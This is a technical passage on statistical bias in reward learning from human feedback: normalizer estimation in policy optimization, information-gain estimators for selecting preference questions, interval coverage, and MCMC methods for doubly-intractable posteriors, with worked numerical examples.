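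The second-order formula predicts a bias of only −0.4 because it assumes that the estimate stays close to the truth. A higher temperature makes the problem much easier.

| Temperature | True log-normalizer | Expected value with 24 samples | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.01 | 5.12 | −1.88 |
| 0.2 | 2.12 | 1.66 | −0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.26 | −0.02 |

The example shows how the bias arises, but it is not a finding about human preferences, because its rewards come from a verifier, a program that checks each answer against a known solution. The same failure would occur with a reward learned from people if the answers they valued most were rare in the reference model's output.

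### When the error reaches the trained model

For a given prompt, an underestimated normalizer raises the target log probability of every answer by the same amount. In the example, the exact normalizer gives a target 3.0 above the reference log probability for a correct answer and 7.0 below it for a wrong one. A model that meets both targets solves the problem 99.9% of the time. If the normalizer is instead estimated from a batch with no correct answers, the target is 10 above the reference log probability for a correct answer and equal to it for a wrong one. No model can meet both of these targets, because the probabilities would add up to 1,102.

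The effect of a biased normalizer on training depends on where the training answers come from. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the bias in the gradient is twice the bias in the log-normalizer, multiplied by the average gradient of the log probabilities of the training answers. If the current model produced those answers, this average gradient is exactly zero because the model's probabilities must add up to one, so an error in the normalizer does not bias the update.

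That protection disappears when the program trains on answers from outside the batch. Suppose the batch in the example had no correct answers, so the estimated log-normalizer is 0, and the program trains on a fixed collection in which 5% of the answers are correct. If training multiplies the probabilities of all correct answers by one factor and those of all wrong answers by another, the best-fitting model solves the problem 44% of the time instead of 99.9%. The rate is this low because most answers in the collection are wrong, and the target for a wrong answer is no change in its probability.

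A\*-PO should be fairly robust to errors in the normalizer because it trains on new answers from the current model, although it takes a few steps on each batch and only the first uses answers from exactly the current model. Its temperature settings support this view. Cheng and colleagues report that it estimates the value with a temperature of 0.5 but uses 0.001 in the regression. For the example prompt, the value is 0.14 at the first temperature and 0.997 at the second. Sampling bias has a much smaller effect, lowering the estimate from 0.14 to 0.11 with the eight reference answers per prompt that A\*-PO uses. A method that needed an accurate normalizer would be unlikely to work with such mismatched temperatures.

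### Evidence from Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization

Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization is more exposed to the bias because it reuses answers from many sources. Its training data include demonstrations from a larger model, the reference model's answers, and both new and old answers from the model in training. The loss for each answer is the squared difference between its log probability under the current model and a target $T$:

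$$\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - T(x,y)\big)^2, \qquad T(x,y) = \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log \hat Z(x) + \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The program estimates $\hat Z(x)$ from 24 reference answers per prompt and keeps it fixed throughout training. The default temperature is 0.2. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in a readable format, and 0 otherwise.

Cheng and colleagues prove that with $K$ reference samples

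$$0 \le \log Z - \mathbb{E}[\log \hat Z] \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2Ka^2}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of $e^{r/\beta}$ and $a$ is the smallest possible value of $e^{r/\beta}$, which is 1 for these rewards. The bound has the same form as the second-order formula but uses $a$ in place of the true normalizer, so it is very loose when rewards are rare. For the 5% prompt at a temperature of 0.2, it allows a bias of 21.5, although the logarithm lies between 0 and 5 and the actual bias is 0.47. The bound proves that the bias shrinks at least as fast as $1/K$, but it does not help in choosing $K$.

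Using the same reference answers to estimate the normalizer and to train the model adds another error of order $1/K$, which the program can avoid by leaving each answer out of the normalizer estimate used to train on it. Sampling from the reference model with truncation, a common setting that excludes unlikely words, causes an error that drawing more samples does not remove. If truncation lowered the success rate in the example from 5% to 4%, the estimated log-normalizer at a temperature of 0.1 would approach 6.8 instead of 7.0. Cheng and colleagues turn truncation off to avoid this error.

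Hard prompts like the one in the example are common in their data. Of the 16,254 training problems, 37% had at most one correct answer among the 24 reference answers. A prompt with a 5% success rate would fall into this group two-thirds of the time. The 95% bound on the error in the log-normalizer averaged 2.9 for this group, which is more than half the possible range, compared with 0.15 for the 19% of problems where all 24 answers were correct.

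The most useful experiment varies the number of reference samples but keeps the training answers and update timing fixed. A second experiment fixes the total at 40 answers per prompt, so using more reference samples leaves fewer answers from the model being trained. The scores are the average percentage of correct answers on four mathematics benchmarks for a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

| Reference samples | Score, other settings fixed | Score, 40 answers in total |
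|---|---|---|
| 8 | 42.36 | 37.23 |
| 16 | 44.15 | Not tested |
| 20 | Not tested | 40.65 |
| 24 | 44.56 | 44.56 |
| 32 | 45.27 | 42.26 |

Increasing the number of reference samples from 8 to 32, with other settings fixed, raised the score by 2.9 points. Each setting had one training run, but scores for the default setting varied by only about 0.02 between runs, so the improvement is unlikely to be chance. This result is the clearest evidence in this area that a better estimate of the normalizer produces a better language model.

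Under the fixed budget, 24 reference samples did best. This result is harder to interpret because the experiment also changed when training started and how many updates followed each round of new answers. With 8 reference samples, the model scored five points lower than in the first experiment, even though training used twice as many of its own answers. A poor normalizer can't explain that difference, since both runs estimated it from 8 samples.

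Neither experiment isolates the bias from chance error. Each prompt's estimate stays the same for the whole run, so its chance error lasts as long as its bias. For the 5% prompt at a temperature of 0.2, the standard deviation of the estimated log-normalizer is 1.1, more than twice the bias. Unlike the bias, chance errors partly cancel across prompts, but a large model can also fit the error in each prompt's estimate. The guarantee that Cheng and colleagues prove for the trained model depends on the typical size of the error, which shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{K}$.

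They also varied the temperature. The score was 41.84 at 0.1, 44.56 at 0.2, 43.15 at 0.4 and 42.60 at 0.8. A poor estimate of the normalizer could explain the drop at 0.1, but lowering the temperature also changes the training objective by weakening the penalty for moving away from the reference.

In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues trained the same small model on general requests from a human preference dataset, using a learned reward model instead of the verifier. The trained model won 8.1% of comparisons on a newer version of Arena-Hard, against 7.5% for a model trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. They reported no results for other numbers of reference samples, so the experiment doesn't show how many a learned reward requires.

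## Choosing which questions to ask people

The methods so far take the human data as given. A learner that chooses its own questions usually ranks them by information gain, and the standard estimator of that gain is a nested Monte Carlo estimator. For yes-or-no questions, a simple rearrangement removes the nesting.

### Information gain

Let $p(\theta)$ be the learner's current belief over candidate rewards $\theta$, and let $p(y \mid \theta)$ be the probability of answer $y$ if $\theta$ is the person's reward. Averaging over the belief gives $p(y)$, the learner's overall prediction. The information gain of the question is

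$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(y \mid \theta) - \log p(y)\big]$$

where the expectation covers rewards drawn from the belief and answers drawn from those rewards. The same quantity is a difference between two entropies. Entropy, $-\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$, measures how unpredictable an answer is. The gain is the entropy of the overall prediction, minus the average entropy that would remain if the learner knew the reward.

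Suppose half of the candidate rewards predict "yes" with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. Averaged over the candidates, "yes" has probability 0.5, so the entropy of the answer is $\log 2 = 0.693$ nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Under each reward, the entropy is 0.325, so the information gain is 0.368. If every reward predicted "yes" with probability 0.5, the answer would be just as unpredictable, but the gain would be zero. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, describe the best questions as those for which individual rewards give confident but strongly conflicting predictions.

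### Two estimators

The direct method draws $N$ rewards from the belief and simulates one answer from each. For every simulated answer $y_n$, it then draws $M$ fresh rewards to estimate the overall probability of that answer:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[\log p(y_n \mid \theta_{n,0}) - \log\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y_n \mid \theta_{n,m})\right)\right]$$

Because the estimator subtracts a logarithm that is too low on average, the estimated gain is too high. In the example, the relative variance of an inner draw is $0.16/0.25 = 0.64$, which gives a bias of about $+0.32/M$. With one inner draw, the expected estimate is 0.879, which exceeds 0.693, the most a yes-or-no answer can provide.

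Rainforth and colleagues avoid this by listing the possible answers, which is their exemption for outcomes that take only a few values. The program draws $N$ rewards once and uses them for everything. It averages their predictions to get $\hat p(y)$ for each answer, then computes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{y} p(y \mid \theta_n)\log p(y \mid \theta_n) \;-\; \sum_{y}\hat p(y)\log \hat p(y)$$

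The first part is a plain average. The second is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which needs only one average per answer, however large $N$ is. Entropy is a concave function of the probabilities, so the estimates of this part and of the gain are both too low on average. The bias in the example is about $-0.32/N$, the same size as before but with the opposite sign.

| Rewards in each average | Nested estimate | Listed estimate |
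|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.879 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.523 | 0.249 |
| 5 | 0.449 | 0.299 |
| 10 | 0.404 | 0.335 |
| 100 | 0.371 | 0.365 |
| Exact | 0.368 | 0.368 |

The sign of the bias depends on whether the reward that produces an answer is also in the average used to predict it. The nested estimator leaves that reward out of the inner average, so it tends to overestimate how surprising the answer is. The listed estimator uses the same rewards to produce the answers and to form the average, so the average predicts the answers too well. With a single reward, the average is identical to that reward's own prediction, and the estimated gain is always zero.

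The listed estimator also needs much less computation. Its mean squared error falls in proportion to $1/N$. The nested estimator uses $T = NM$ inner draws, and its mean squared error falls at best in proportion to $1/T^{2/3}$. A thousandfold increase in draws therefore divides the squared error by about 1,000 for the listed estimator and by at most about 100 for the nested one.

Rainforth and colleagues compared the two estimators on a question from psychology, "Would you prefer £A now, or £B in D days?" Their model describes a person by how steeply they discount delayed money and how variable their answers are. At the centre of their prior, £100 in 50 days is worth about £64 today. They fixed the delayed offer at £100 in 50 days and estimated the information gain for immediate offers from £1 to £100. With 10,000 draws per estimate, the nested results varied far more across ten runs. The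 convergence rates at an offer of £70 also matched the theory. This variation matters because the learner asks whichever question has the highest estimate, and that estimate may be highest only by chance.

### Small ensembles

Researchers who use neural networks often represent the belief with an ensemble, a few reward models trained separately on the same data. If the models behave like independent draws from the belief, the listed column of the table applies to them. The formula predicts that an ensemble of three understates the gain by 29%, and the exact figure is 32%. An ensemble of ten understates it by 9%.

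The bias lowers the estimated gain most for questions on which the rewards disagree most. When half the rewards predict 0.6 and half predict 0.4, the estimate loses only $0.02/N$, compared with $0.32/N$ for the 0.9 and 0.1 question. But the true gain from the 0.6 and 0.4 question is only 0.020, so the proportional loss is similar. For evenly split questions like these, the learner therefore still prefers the right question on average.

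The bias does more harm when only a few rewards disagree with the rest. Suppose one reward in ten predicts "yes" to question X with probability 0.99 and the rest predict it with probability 0.01. On question Y, half predict "yes" with probability 0.85 and half with probability 0.15. Question X is slightly better, with an information gain of 0.286 nats against 0.270. But an ensemble of three includes none of the minority rewards 73% of the time, and its estimated gain for X is then zero. On average, it estimates 0.157 for X and 0.182 for Y, which reverses their order. The order is still wrong with ten models (0.239 against 0.245) but correct with 100 (0.282 against 0.268). Small ensembles therefore tend to pass over questions that would test an unusual but plausible reward.

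A simpler measure, disagreement, does not have this problem. If a fraction $p$ of the models prefer option A, disagreement is $p(1-p)$. With $N$ independent models, its expected value is exactly $1 - 1/N$ times the true value for every question, so the bias cannot change how questions rank by expected disagreement. But disagreement ignores how confident the models are. A split between predictions of 0.51 and 0.49 counts as much as one between 0.99 and 0.01, although the information gains are 0.0002 and 0.637.

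### When listing the answers is not enough

A program cannot list every sentence a person might type, so free-form answers again require the nested estimator. Suppose there are 100 possible sentences and 100 equally likely rewards, and each reward predicts its own sentence with probability 0.9 and splits the remaining 0.1 evenly among the others. The true information gain is 3.82 nats. With ten inner draws, the expected estimate is 5.68 nats, because the draws usually don't include the reward that favours the simulated sentence. This estimate exceeds the $\log 100 = 4.61$ nats that would be gained by learning exactly which reward was correct. With 1,000 inner draws, the bias falls to about 0.04 nats.

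The same difficulty arises with continuous measurements. Tsilifis, Ghanem and Hajali (2015), in *Efficient Bayesian experimentation using an expected information gain lower bound*, chose where to measure pollutants on a contaminated site. To reduce the nested bias, they maximized a lower bound on the gain, which replaces the average of a logarithm with the logarithm of an average. The program then takes a single logarithm of an average over all $NM$ combinations, and the bias shrinks in proportion to $1/(NM)$ instead of $1/M$. However, the bound can rank questions differently from the gain. Their version also assumes measurement noise of constant size, which poorly describes people who find some questions harder than others.

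Nesting can return even for yes-or-no questions if the answer depends on something the learner doesn't care about. Statisticians call this a nuisance parameter. Sloman, Bharti and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Active Learning in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters*, simulated a person with a stable preference $\theta$, which the learner wants to know, and a nuisance parameter $\psi$ that might represent how accurately the person takes in the options in a particular setting. The probability of an answer given $\theta$ is now itself an average over $\psi$:

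$$p(y \mid \theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\psi}\big[p(y \mid \theta, \psi)\big]$$

The program can still list both answers, but it needs a separate inner average for every value of $\theta$. Sloman and colleagues used 10,000 outer samples with 100 inner samples each, or a million combinations per question.

They also required each inner set to include the value of $\psi$ that generated the answer, which prevents extreme results when only a few values make an answer likely. This reverses the bias, because the inner average now tends to overstate the answer's probability, and its logarithm enters the gain with a plus sign. Suppose the answer depends only on $\psi$, and half of its values give "yes" a probability of 0.9 while the other half give it 0.1. The question reveals nothing about $\theta$, but with three inner samples, including the generating value, the expected estimated gain is 0.119. With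 three fresh samples instead, it would be −0.155. At 100 inner samples, the error is only about 0.003 in either direction.

### What a badly chosen question costs

A poor estimate of information gain wastes people's time. In the original example, each answer raises the log odds of the correct half of the rewards by an average of 1.76 for the 0.9 and 0.1 question and 0.08 for the 0.6 and 0.4 question. Going from even odds to 99 to 1 therefore takes about 3 answers to the first question or 57 to the second.

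But it does not bias the learner's belief if the choice model and prior are correct. After each answer, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each candidate reward $\theta$ by $p(y \mid \theta)$. The rule for choosing the question depends only on earlier answers, so it contributes the same factor for every candidate and cancels.

Sloman and colleagues measure a question's benefit by the expected change in the log probability that the learner assigns to the true reward, $\theta^*$. Without nuisance parameters, this equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the answers that $\theta^*$ predicts and the learner's overall prediction, which is never negative. On average, a question therefore raises the log probability of $\theta^*$, or leaves it unchanged if the two predictions match, although a single unlucky answer can still lower it.

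This guarantee fails if the learner is wrong about a nuisance parameter. Suppose a learner gives even odds to two rewards, one under which people choose A 60% of the time and one under which they choose it 40%. The second is correct, but the program always shows A first, and people's habit of picking the first option raises A's share to 70%. Each answer lowers the log probability of the correct reward by 0.10 on average. More answers make the learner more confident in the wrong reward, even if it calculates every information gain exactly.

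Sloman and colleagues call this negative interference. In their preference simulation, they drew 10,000 combinations of true parameters from the learner's own prior and asked the question with the highest estimated gain about $\theta$. In 25% of cases, the learner's beliefs about $\theta$ were expected to move away from the truth. Also asking questions that reveal $\psi$ could protect against this, but the questions most informative about $\theta$ were different ones, on which $\psi$ had almost no effect.

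### Current practice

Recent work on comparisons between two behaviours generally uses the listed form, so it avoids the upward nested bias. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* sums over both answers, using reward weights that a Markov chain draws from the current belief. To speed up the sampling, it replaces the logistic choice model with a function that treats all rewards that agree with the person's answer as equally plausible, however strongly they agree. Drawing more samples would not remove the error this substitution introduces.

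Shin and colleagues estimated information gain and disagreement for neural-network rewards, using either an ensemble or dropout, which randomly switches off parts of one network to imitate several. They trained simulated robots on the learned rewards. With ensembles, disagreement produced the better-performing robot on 10 of 16 datasets and information gain on the other 6. On the five datasets where the reward made a substantial difference to performance, disagreement beat random questions on four and information gain beat them on three. They recommend ensemble disagreement. The downward bias of small ensembles could have put information gain at a disadvantage, but with three runs per dataset the results are too noisy to tell.

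*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, September 2026) presents a method that makes larger samples practical. It keeps a normal distribution over 200 combinations of a network's parameters instead of training several networks. After each answer, an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements, updates the distribution. The program then draws 100 reward models from it and computes the listed estimate. The ensemble used for comparison had five models because each needs its own training, and it still took about five times as long as the new method. In the running example, increasing the number of models from five to 100 reduces the understatement of the gain from 19% to 1%.

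Zhou and Biyik tested five methods on 12 simulated control tasks. Each learner chose 60 questions from a pool of 150,000, and a program answered them according to a known reward, with some mistakes. The new method predicted held-out answers better than the ensemble, and it remained the best method when each used only five models. In a separate test, the number of models evidently made little difference to the new method, whose final log-likelihood was −0.220 with five models, −0.255 with 100 and −0.223 with 150.

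Choosing questions by information gain instead of at random helped the five-model ensemble most, raising its score, a normalized measure of how quickly predictions improved, by 0.12. The new method's score rose by 0.01, which was not statistically significant ($p = 0.077$), but it also learned well from random questions, which left less room for improvement. The ensemble's improvement shows that an ensemble with a sizeable downward bias can still choose useful questions, as the near-constant proportional loss on evenly split questions would suggest.

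Of three selection rules, only information gain did at least as well as random questions for essentially every method. Disagreement and plain entropy, which measures only how unpredictable the answer is, did worse, contrary to Shin and colleagues' recommendation. However, Shin and colleagues scored the trained robots, while Zhou and Biyik scored predictions of held-out answers. When Zhou and Biyik trained robots on the learned rewards, all the methods performed similarly.

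The advantage of active selection also disappeared on preference labels from a crowd of human annotators, where no method did better with chosen questions than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to disagreement among annotators, which a model of a single person's reward cannot represent. If they are right, the choice model is wrong, and a more accurate estimate of information gain would not fix it.

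## How certain the learner claims to be

A learned reward usually comes with a statement of its uncertainty, which helps people decide whether to trust it and helps a learner decide what to ask next. Nested bias makes that statement less reliable as human data accumulate. The shift in the fitted reward is proportional to $1/M$, while the standard error, which sets the width of a confidence interval, is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$. Their ratio therefore grows:

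$$\frac{\text{bias}}{\text{standard error}} \;\propto\; \frac{\sqrt{N}}{M}$$

With the same inner sampling, 100 times as much human data makes this ratio ten times as large, because the interval narrows while its centre stays at the wrong value.

### A 95% interval that is right half the time

In the earlier example with ten behaviours, a program that estimates the normalizer from $M$ uniform samples overestimates the favoured behaviour's reward of 2 by about $3.9/M$. The Fisher information per demonstration is 0.248, so the standard error after $N$ demonstrations is $1/\sqrt{0.248N}$, or about $2.0/\sqrt{N}$.

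A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated datasets. If the bias is $r$ standard errors, the actual share, called the coverage, is $\Phi(1.96 - r) - \Phi(-1.96 - r)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Samples per batch | Demonstrations | Bias | Standard error | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.039 | 0.201 | 95% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.064 | 91% |
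| 100 | 10,000 | 0.039 | 0.020 | 51% |
| 100 | 100,000 | 0.039 | 0.006 | Below 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.020 | 95% |

With 100 samples and 10,000 demonstrations, a typical interval runs from 2.00 to 2.08, so the true value of 2 is at its lower edge. The fitted reward is still good for most purposes, but a researcher testing whether the reward equals 2 would wrongly reject that value about half the time.

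The calculation assumes that the choice model is correct and that only one reward is unknown. It also assumes that the program draws a fresh batch of samples for every update, so that chance errors in the normalizer average out. If the program instead keeps one set of 100 samples for the whole fit, the favoured behaviour might appear nine or eleven times instead of ten, which shifts the fitted reward by about 0.11. The usual standard error leaves out this variation because it is calculated as if the normalizer were known. Coverage then falls to 28% with 1,000 demonstrations and 13% with 10,000, so chance error in a shared normalizer can reduce coverage more than the bias does.

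Finally, the calculation assumes that the standard error is right, but in models where tastes differ between people, too few draws can make it much too small.

### Few draws can make a taste spread look certain

In the earlier two-choice example, half the people have a taste of $+2$ and half have a taste of $-2$, so the true spread is 2. With 1,000 people and exact probabilities, the fitted spread is 2 with a standard error of 0.08. With one draw per person, the fitted spread is 0 with a reported standard error of about 0.045, so the wrong estimate looks almost twice as precise as the correct one.

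Chiou and Walker explain why a fit with one draw always looks well determined. The program multiplies an attribute by a random number for each person, and the taste spread is the coefficient on the resulting noise variable. This makes the model an ordinary logit, whose log-likelihood has a single peak. Because random noise does not predict choices, fitting the model to a large dataset gives a spread close to zero with a small standard error.

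In tests on artificial datasets of 10,000 choices, using fewer random draws gave smaller standard errors but less accurate estimates. In the first dataset, the true spread was 2. Ten draws gave an estimate of 0.15 with a standard error of 0.06, while 1,000 draws gave 2.38 with a standard error of 0.32. In the second, two attributes each had a true spread of 1. For one of them, 25 draws gave 0.50 with a standard error of 0.02, while 2,000 draws gave 0.92 with a standard error of 0.13. The interval from 25 draws was about six times narrower than the one from 2,000, but its estimate was 25 standard errors below the true value.

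Each result comes from a single dataset, so it does not give a coverage rate, but misses this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. The figures also support the claim that too few draws shrink the fitted taste spread more directly than the German travel diary does.

Chiou and Walker are mainly concerned with unidentified parameters, which the model or the data cannot determine at all. With exact probabilities, the log-likelihood for such a model is flat in some direction, and the program should fail to converge. Too few draws can create a false peak, because sampling error lowers the log-likelihood more for large spreads than for small ones. The table shows how many draws it took to expose the problem in three datasets. Shuffled Halton draws are a variant of the evenly spaced Halton sequence.

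| Dataset | Choices | Draws that hid the problem | Draws that exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households choosing telephone plans | 434 | 5,000 random or 1,000 Halton | 2,000 Halton |
| Households choosing where to buy a DVD | 3,132 | 200 random or 100 Halton | 1,000 random, 200 Halton or 100 shuffled Halton |
| Artificial choices among four options | 2,000 | 2,000 random, 2,000 Halton or 1,000 shuffled Halton | 2,000 shuffled Halton |

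The telephone model had one spread for plans with a flat fee and another for plans that charge by use, but only the sum of the two variances can be estimated from choices. With 2,000 random draws, the estimated spread was significant for flat-fee plans but not for the others. With 5,000, the reverse was true. The square root of the summed variances barely changed, from 3.02 to 3.08. A researcher who ran only one of these fits would have reported an effect of the random draws as a finding about customers.

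In the DVD data, 200 random draws gave an estimated taste spread for video shops of 1.50 with a standard error of 0.45, which is significant at the 1% level. With 1,000 draws, the program found no solution. An earlier warning sign appeared in the artificial data, where the standard error of one spread rose from 0.12 with 250 random draws to 0.20 with 1,000 and 0.44 with 2,000. Chiou and Walker conclude that no single number of draws is always safe and that researchers should check whether both the estimates and their standard errors stay stable as they add draws.

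### Bayesian reward learning

Bayesian methods describe uncertainty with a posterior distribution over rewards instead of an interval around one estimate. In *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023) argue that this suits learning from demonstrations because many rewards can explain the same behaviour equally well.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) notes that the ordinary reward models used to train chatbots give scores with no measure of uncertainty. It suggests estimating that uncertainty with an ensemble, or a Bayesian treatment of the network's last layer, and lowering the reward where the model is unsure. It warns that this helps only if the estimated variance tracks the real uncertainty. Nested bias could prevent that, because ensemble members fitted with the same small number of inner samples would tend to err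 in the same direction, and their disagreement would not reveal the shared error.

The original method for demonstrations comes from Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They apply the Boltzmann formula to each action, using the total reward that would follow if the person acted optimally from then on. Multiplying the probabilities of the observed actions by a prior gives the posterior, up to a constant.

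The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm explores this posterior. From its current reward $\theta$, it proposes a nearby reward $\theta'$ and divides the posterior probability of $\theta'$ by that of $\theta$. It moves to $\theta'$ if this ratio is above 1, and otherwise moves with a probability equal to the ratio. This rule assumes that proposals in the two directions are equally likely. Over many steps, the algorithm visits each reward in proportion to that reward's posterior probability. Ramachandran and Amir also reduce computation by updating the previous optimal plan at each step instead of planning from scratch.

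Constants cancel in the ratio, but the normalizer of the choice model does not, because it depends on the reward. Ramachandran and Amir's formula for the posterior nevertheless absorbs it into a constant. In the ten-behaviour example, each demonstration of the favoured behaviour would then multiply the posterior by $e^\theta$, so larger rewards would always look better.

In *MCMC for doubly-intractable distributions* (2012, first presented in 2006), Murray, Ghahramani and MacKay call a posterior doubly intractable when the program cannot compute this normalizer. An exact answer would take infinitely many steps, each requiring an infeasible calculation.

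### When an unbiased likelihood is enough

In some models, the program can estimate the likelihood itself without bias. In mixed logit, for example, the average probability over randomly drawn tastes has the correct expected value. The posterior can then be exact even with one inner draw. Andrieu and Roberts (2009), in *The pseudo-marginal approach for efficient Monte Carlo computations*, developed the general theory from a method in genetics.

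Let $u$ stand for the random numbers behind an estimate, $h(u)$ for their distribution and $\hat L(\theta, u)$ for the estimated likelihood. The program runs Metropolis-Hastings on the pair $(\theta, u)$, with a target proportional to

$$p(\theta)\,h(u)\,\hat L(\theta, u)$$

Averaging over $u$ replaces $\hat L$ with its expected value, the exact likelihood $L(\theta)$. The result is $p(\theta)L(\theta)$, the correct posterior up to a constant. *Approximating Bayes in the 21st Century* (2021) gives the same argument. There is no nested bias because the estimate enters linearly.

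Suppose a learner sees one choice and starts with even odds on the two candidate rewards compared earlier. The first reward gives the choice a probability of 0.5 (the average of 0.2 and 0.8), and the second gives it 0.48. The exact posterior probability of the first reward is therefore $0.5/0.98$, or 51%. With one draw, the estimated likelihood of the first reward is either 0.2 or 0.8. The program always accepts a move to the second reward when the estimate is 0.2, but accepts only 60% of the time when the estimate is 0.8. The longer stays after high estimates exactly balance the shorter stays after low ones, so the program spends 51% of its time at the first reward.

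This works only if the program keeps the current estimate until it accepts a move. If it makes new estimates for both rewards at every step, it spends 47% of its time at the first reward and ranks the two in the wrong order.

If the program keeps old estimates, it may reject every proposal for a long time after a very high one. *Efficient implementation of Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2012) recommends using enough inner samples to keep the standard deviation of the estimated log-likelihood between about 1.0 and 1.7. In the running example, the variance of the estimated log-likelihood is roughly $0.36N/M$, so a standard deviation of 1 requires about 360 draws per choice for 1,000 choices and 3,600 for 10,000. The total number of draws therefore grows with the square of the number of choices.

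### Why the normalizer is harder

With demonstrations, the program's estimate of the normalizer is unbiased, but dividing by it makes the likelihood too high on average. In the ten-behaviour example with five uniform samples, the likelihood is 24% too high at a reward of 2 and exactly right at a reward of 0, where all the samples have equal weight. If ten demonstrations share one batch, the error is raised to the tenth power before averaging, and the likelihood at a reward of 2 is about 80 times too high. Pseudo-marginal sampling with these estimates would converge to a posterior biased toward large rewards.

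The exchange algorithm of Murray and colleagues avoids computing the normalizer. Write $f(y;\theta)$ for the exponentiated reward of behaviour $y$, before dividing by the normalizer. For one demonstration $y$, each step works as follows:

1. Propose a new reward $\theta'$.
2. Simulate a behaviour $w$ from the choice model under $\theta'$.
3. Compute the ratio below, and accept $\theta'$ with that probability, or always if the ratio is above 1.

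$$\frac{p(\theta')\,f(y;\theta')}{p(\theta)\,f(y;\theta)} \times \frac{f(w;\theta)}{f(w;\theta')}$$

The step amounts to proposing that $\theta$ and $\theta'$ swap roles. Before the swap, $\theta$ accounts for the real behaviour and $\theta'$ for the simulated behaviour. Both arrangements divide by the same two normalizers, so the normalizers cancel.

Suppose the two candidate rewards for the favoured behaviour are 2 and 3, equally likely beforehand, and the person demonstrates that behaviour once. The program always accepts a move from 2 to 3. For a move from 3 to 2, it simulates a behaviour under the reward of 2. It accepts the move if the simulated behaviour is the favoured one, which happens 45% of the time, and otherwise accepts with probability 0.37. Overall it accepts 65% of these moves, so it spends $1/1.65$, or 60%, of its time at the reward of 3, which is the exact posterior probability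 of that reward.

*On Russian Roulette Estimates for Bayesian Inference with Doubly-Intractable Likelihoods* (2013) calls such methods "a major methodological step forward" because they target the exact posterior. But the algorithm needs exact draws from the choice model, which are rarely available for robot movements. According to *Exact and Approximate MCMC for Doubly-intractable Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2025), it also needs a separate simulated behaviour for each demonstration. Programs often replace the exact draw with the result of a short inner Markov chain, a method called double Metropolis-Hastings. The 2025 paper says this "destroys the theoretical validity" of the algorithm.

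### Plugging in a noisy likelihood

Many programs put a new estimate into the acceptance ratio at every step. *Noisy Monte Carlo* (Alquier, Friel and colleagues, 2014) bounds the resulting error when the exact algorithm converges quickly from any starting point. The bound is proportional to the average error in the ratio, so it shrinks with better inner estimates but not with more steps.

Without such conditions, the noisy version may not converge at all. *Stability of Noisy Metropolis-Hastings* (Medina-Aguayo, Lee and Roberts, 2015) gives an example on the whole numbers, where each number is half as probable as the one before. With the paper's settings, the exact algorithm moves up 12.5% of the time and down 25%, so it stays near the small, probable numbers. With one inner sample, each estimate is either 0.27 or 1.61 times the truth, and the noisy version moves up 25.4% of the time and down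 25.0%, so it drifts upward forever. The noisy version becomes stable with enough inner samples, while pseudo-marginal sampling is stable even with one.

A noisy program can also appear to work better than an exact one. In a time-series model with 250 inner samples, Medina-Aguayo and colleagues found that the noisy version accepted 28% of proposals, compared with 10% for pseudo-marginal sampling and 26% with the exact likelihood. The noisy version explored faster, but its posterior was wrong. With 750 inner samples, its posterior was closer to the true one.

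Reward learning has its own plug-in methods. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a reward function written by an engineer as evidence of what the engineer wants. Computing the normalizer exactly would require solving a planning problem for every reward the engineer could have written, so the method estimates the normalizer from a finite sample. The robot then plans for the worst case among rewards drawn from the posterior, which in simulations helped it avoid lava the engineer had not anticipated.

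This kind of caution requires a wide enough posterior, because a robot can only guard against rewards that appear among its samples. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that choosing the worst case separately at each time step was much more robust than choosing it once for a whole route. They suspect the approximate posterior is the reason, since a single sampled reward is unlikely to capture the worst case for every type of terrain at once.

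*Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (Hoegerman and Losey, 2023) provides the most direct comparison of ways to handle the normalizer. In its simulations, 100 simulated people each gave a robot arm three demonstrations of pushing a box, closing a door or pouring coffee. Ignoring the normalizer gave the least accurate rewards in every task. Double Metropolis-Hastings gave the most accurate, ahead of estimating the normalizer from uniform samples or replacing it with its largest term. It also did best when ten people physically corrected a real arm.

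As printed, Hoegerman and Losey's algorithm for separate demonstrations compares all of them with a single simulated behaviour, whereas the exchange algorithm needs one for each demonstration. In the example with rewards of 2 and 3, suppose two of three demonstrations show the favoured behaviour. The exact posterior probability of 3 is then 57%, and the shortcut gives 52% even with exact draws. With 45 favoured behaviours in 100 demonstrations, the exact probability is about 0.0004%, but the shortcut gives 41%. The learner would stay uncertain even though its data almost rule out a reward of 3, whereas in the coverage example it was overconfident. The experiments could not expose this problem because they used only three demonstrations per person. Hoegerman and Losey also scored the average of the sampled rewards, which does not test whether the posterior has the right width.

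## Dividing a budget between human data and inner samples

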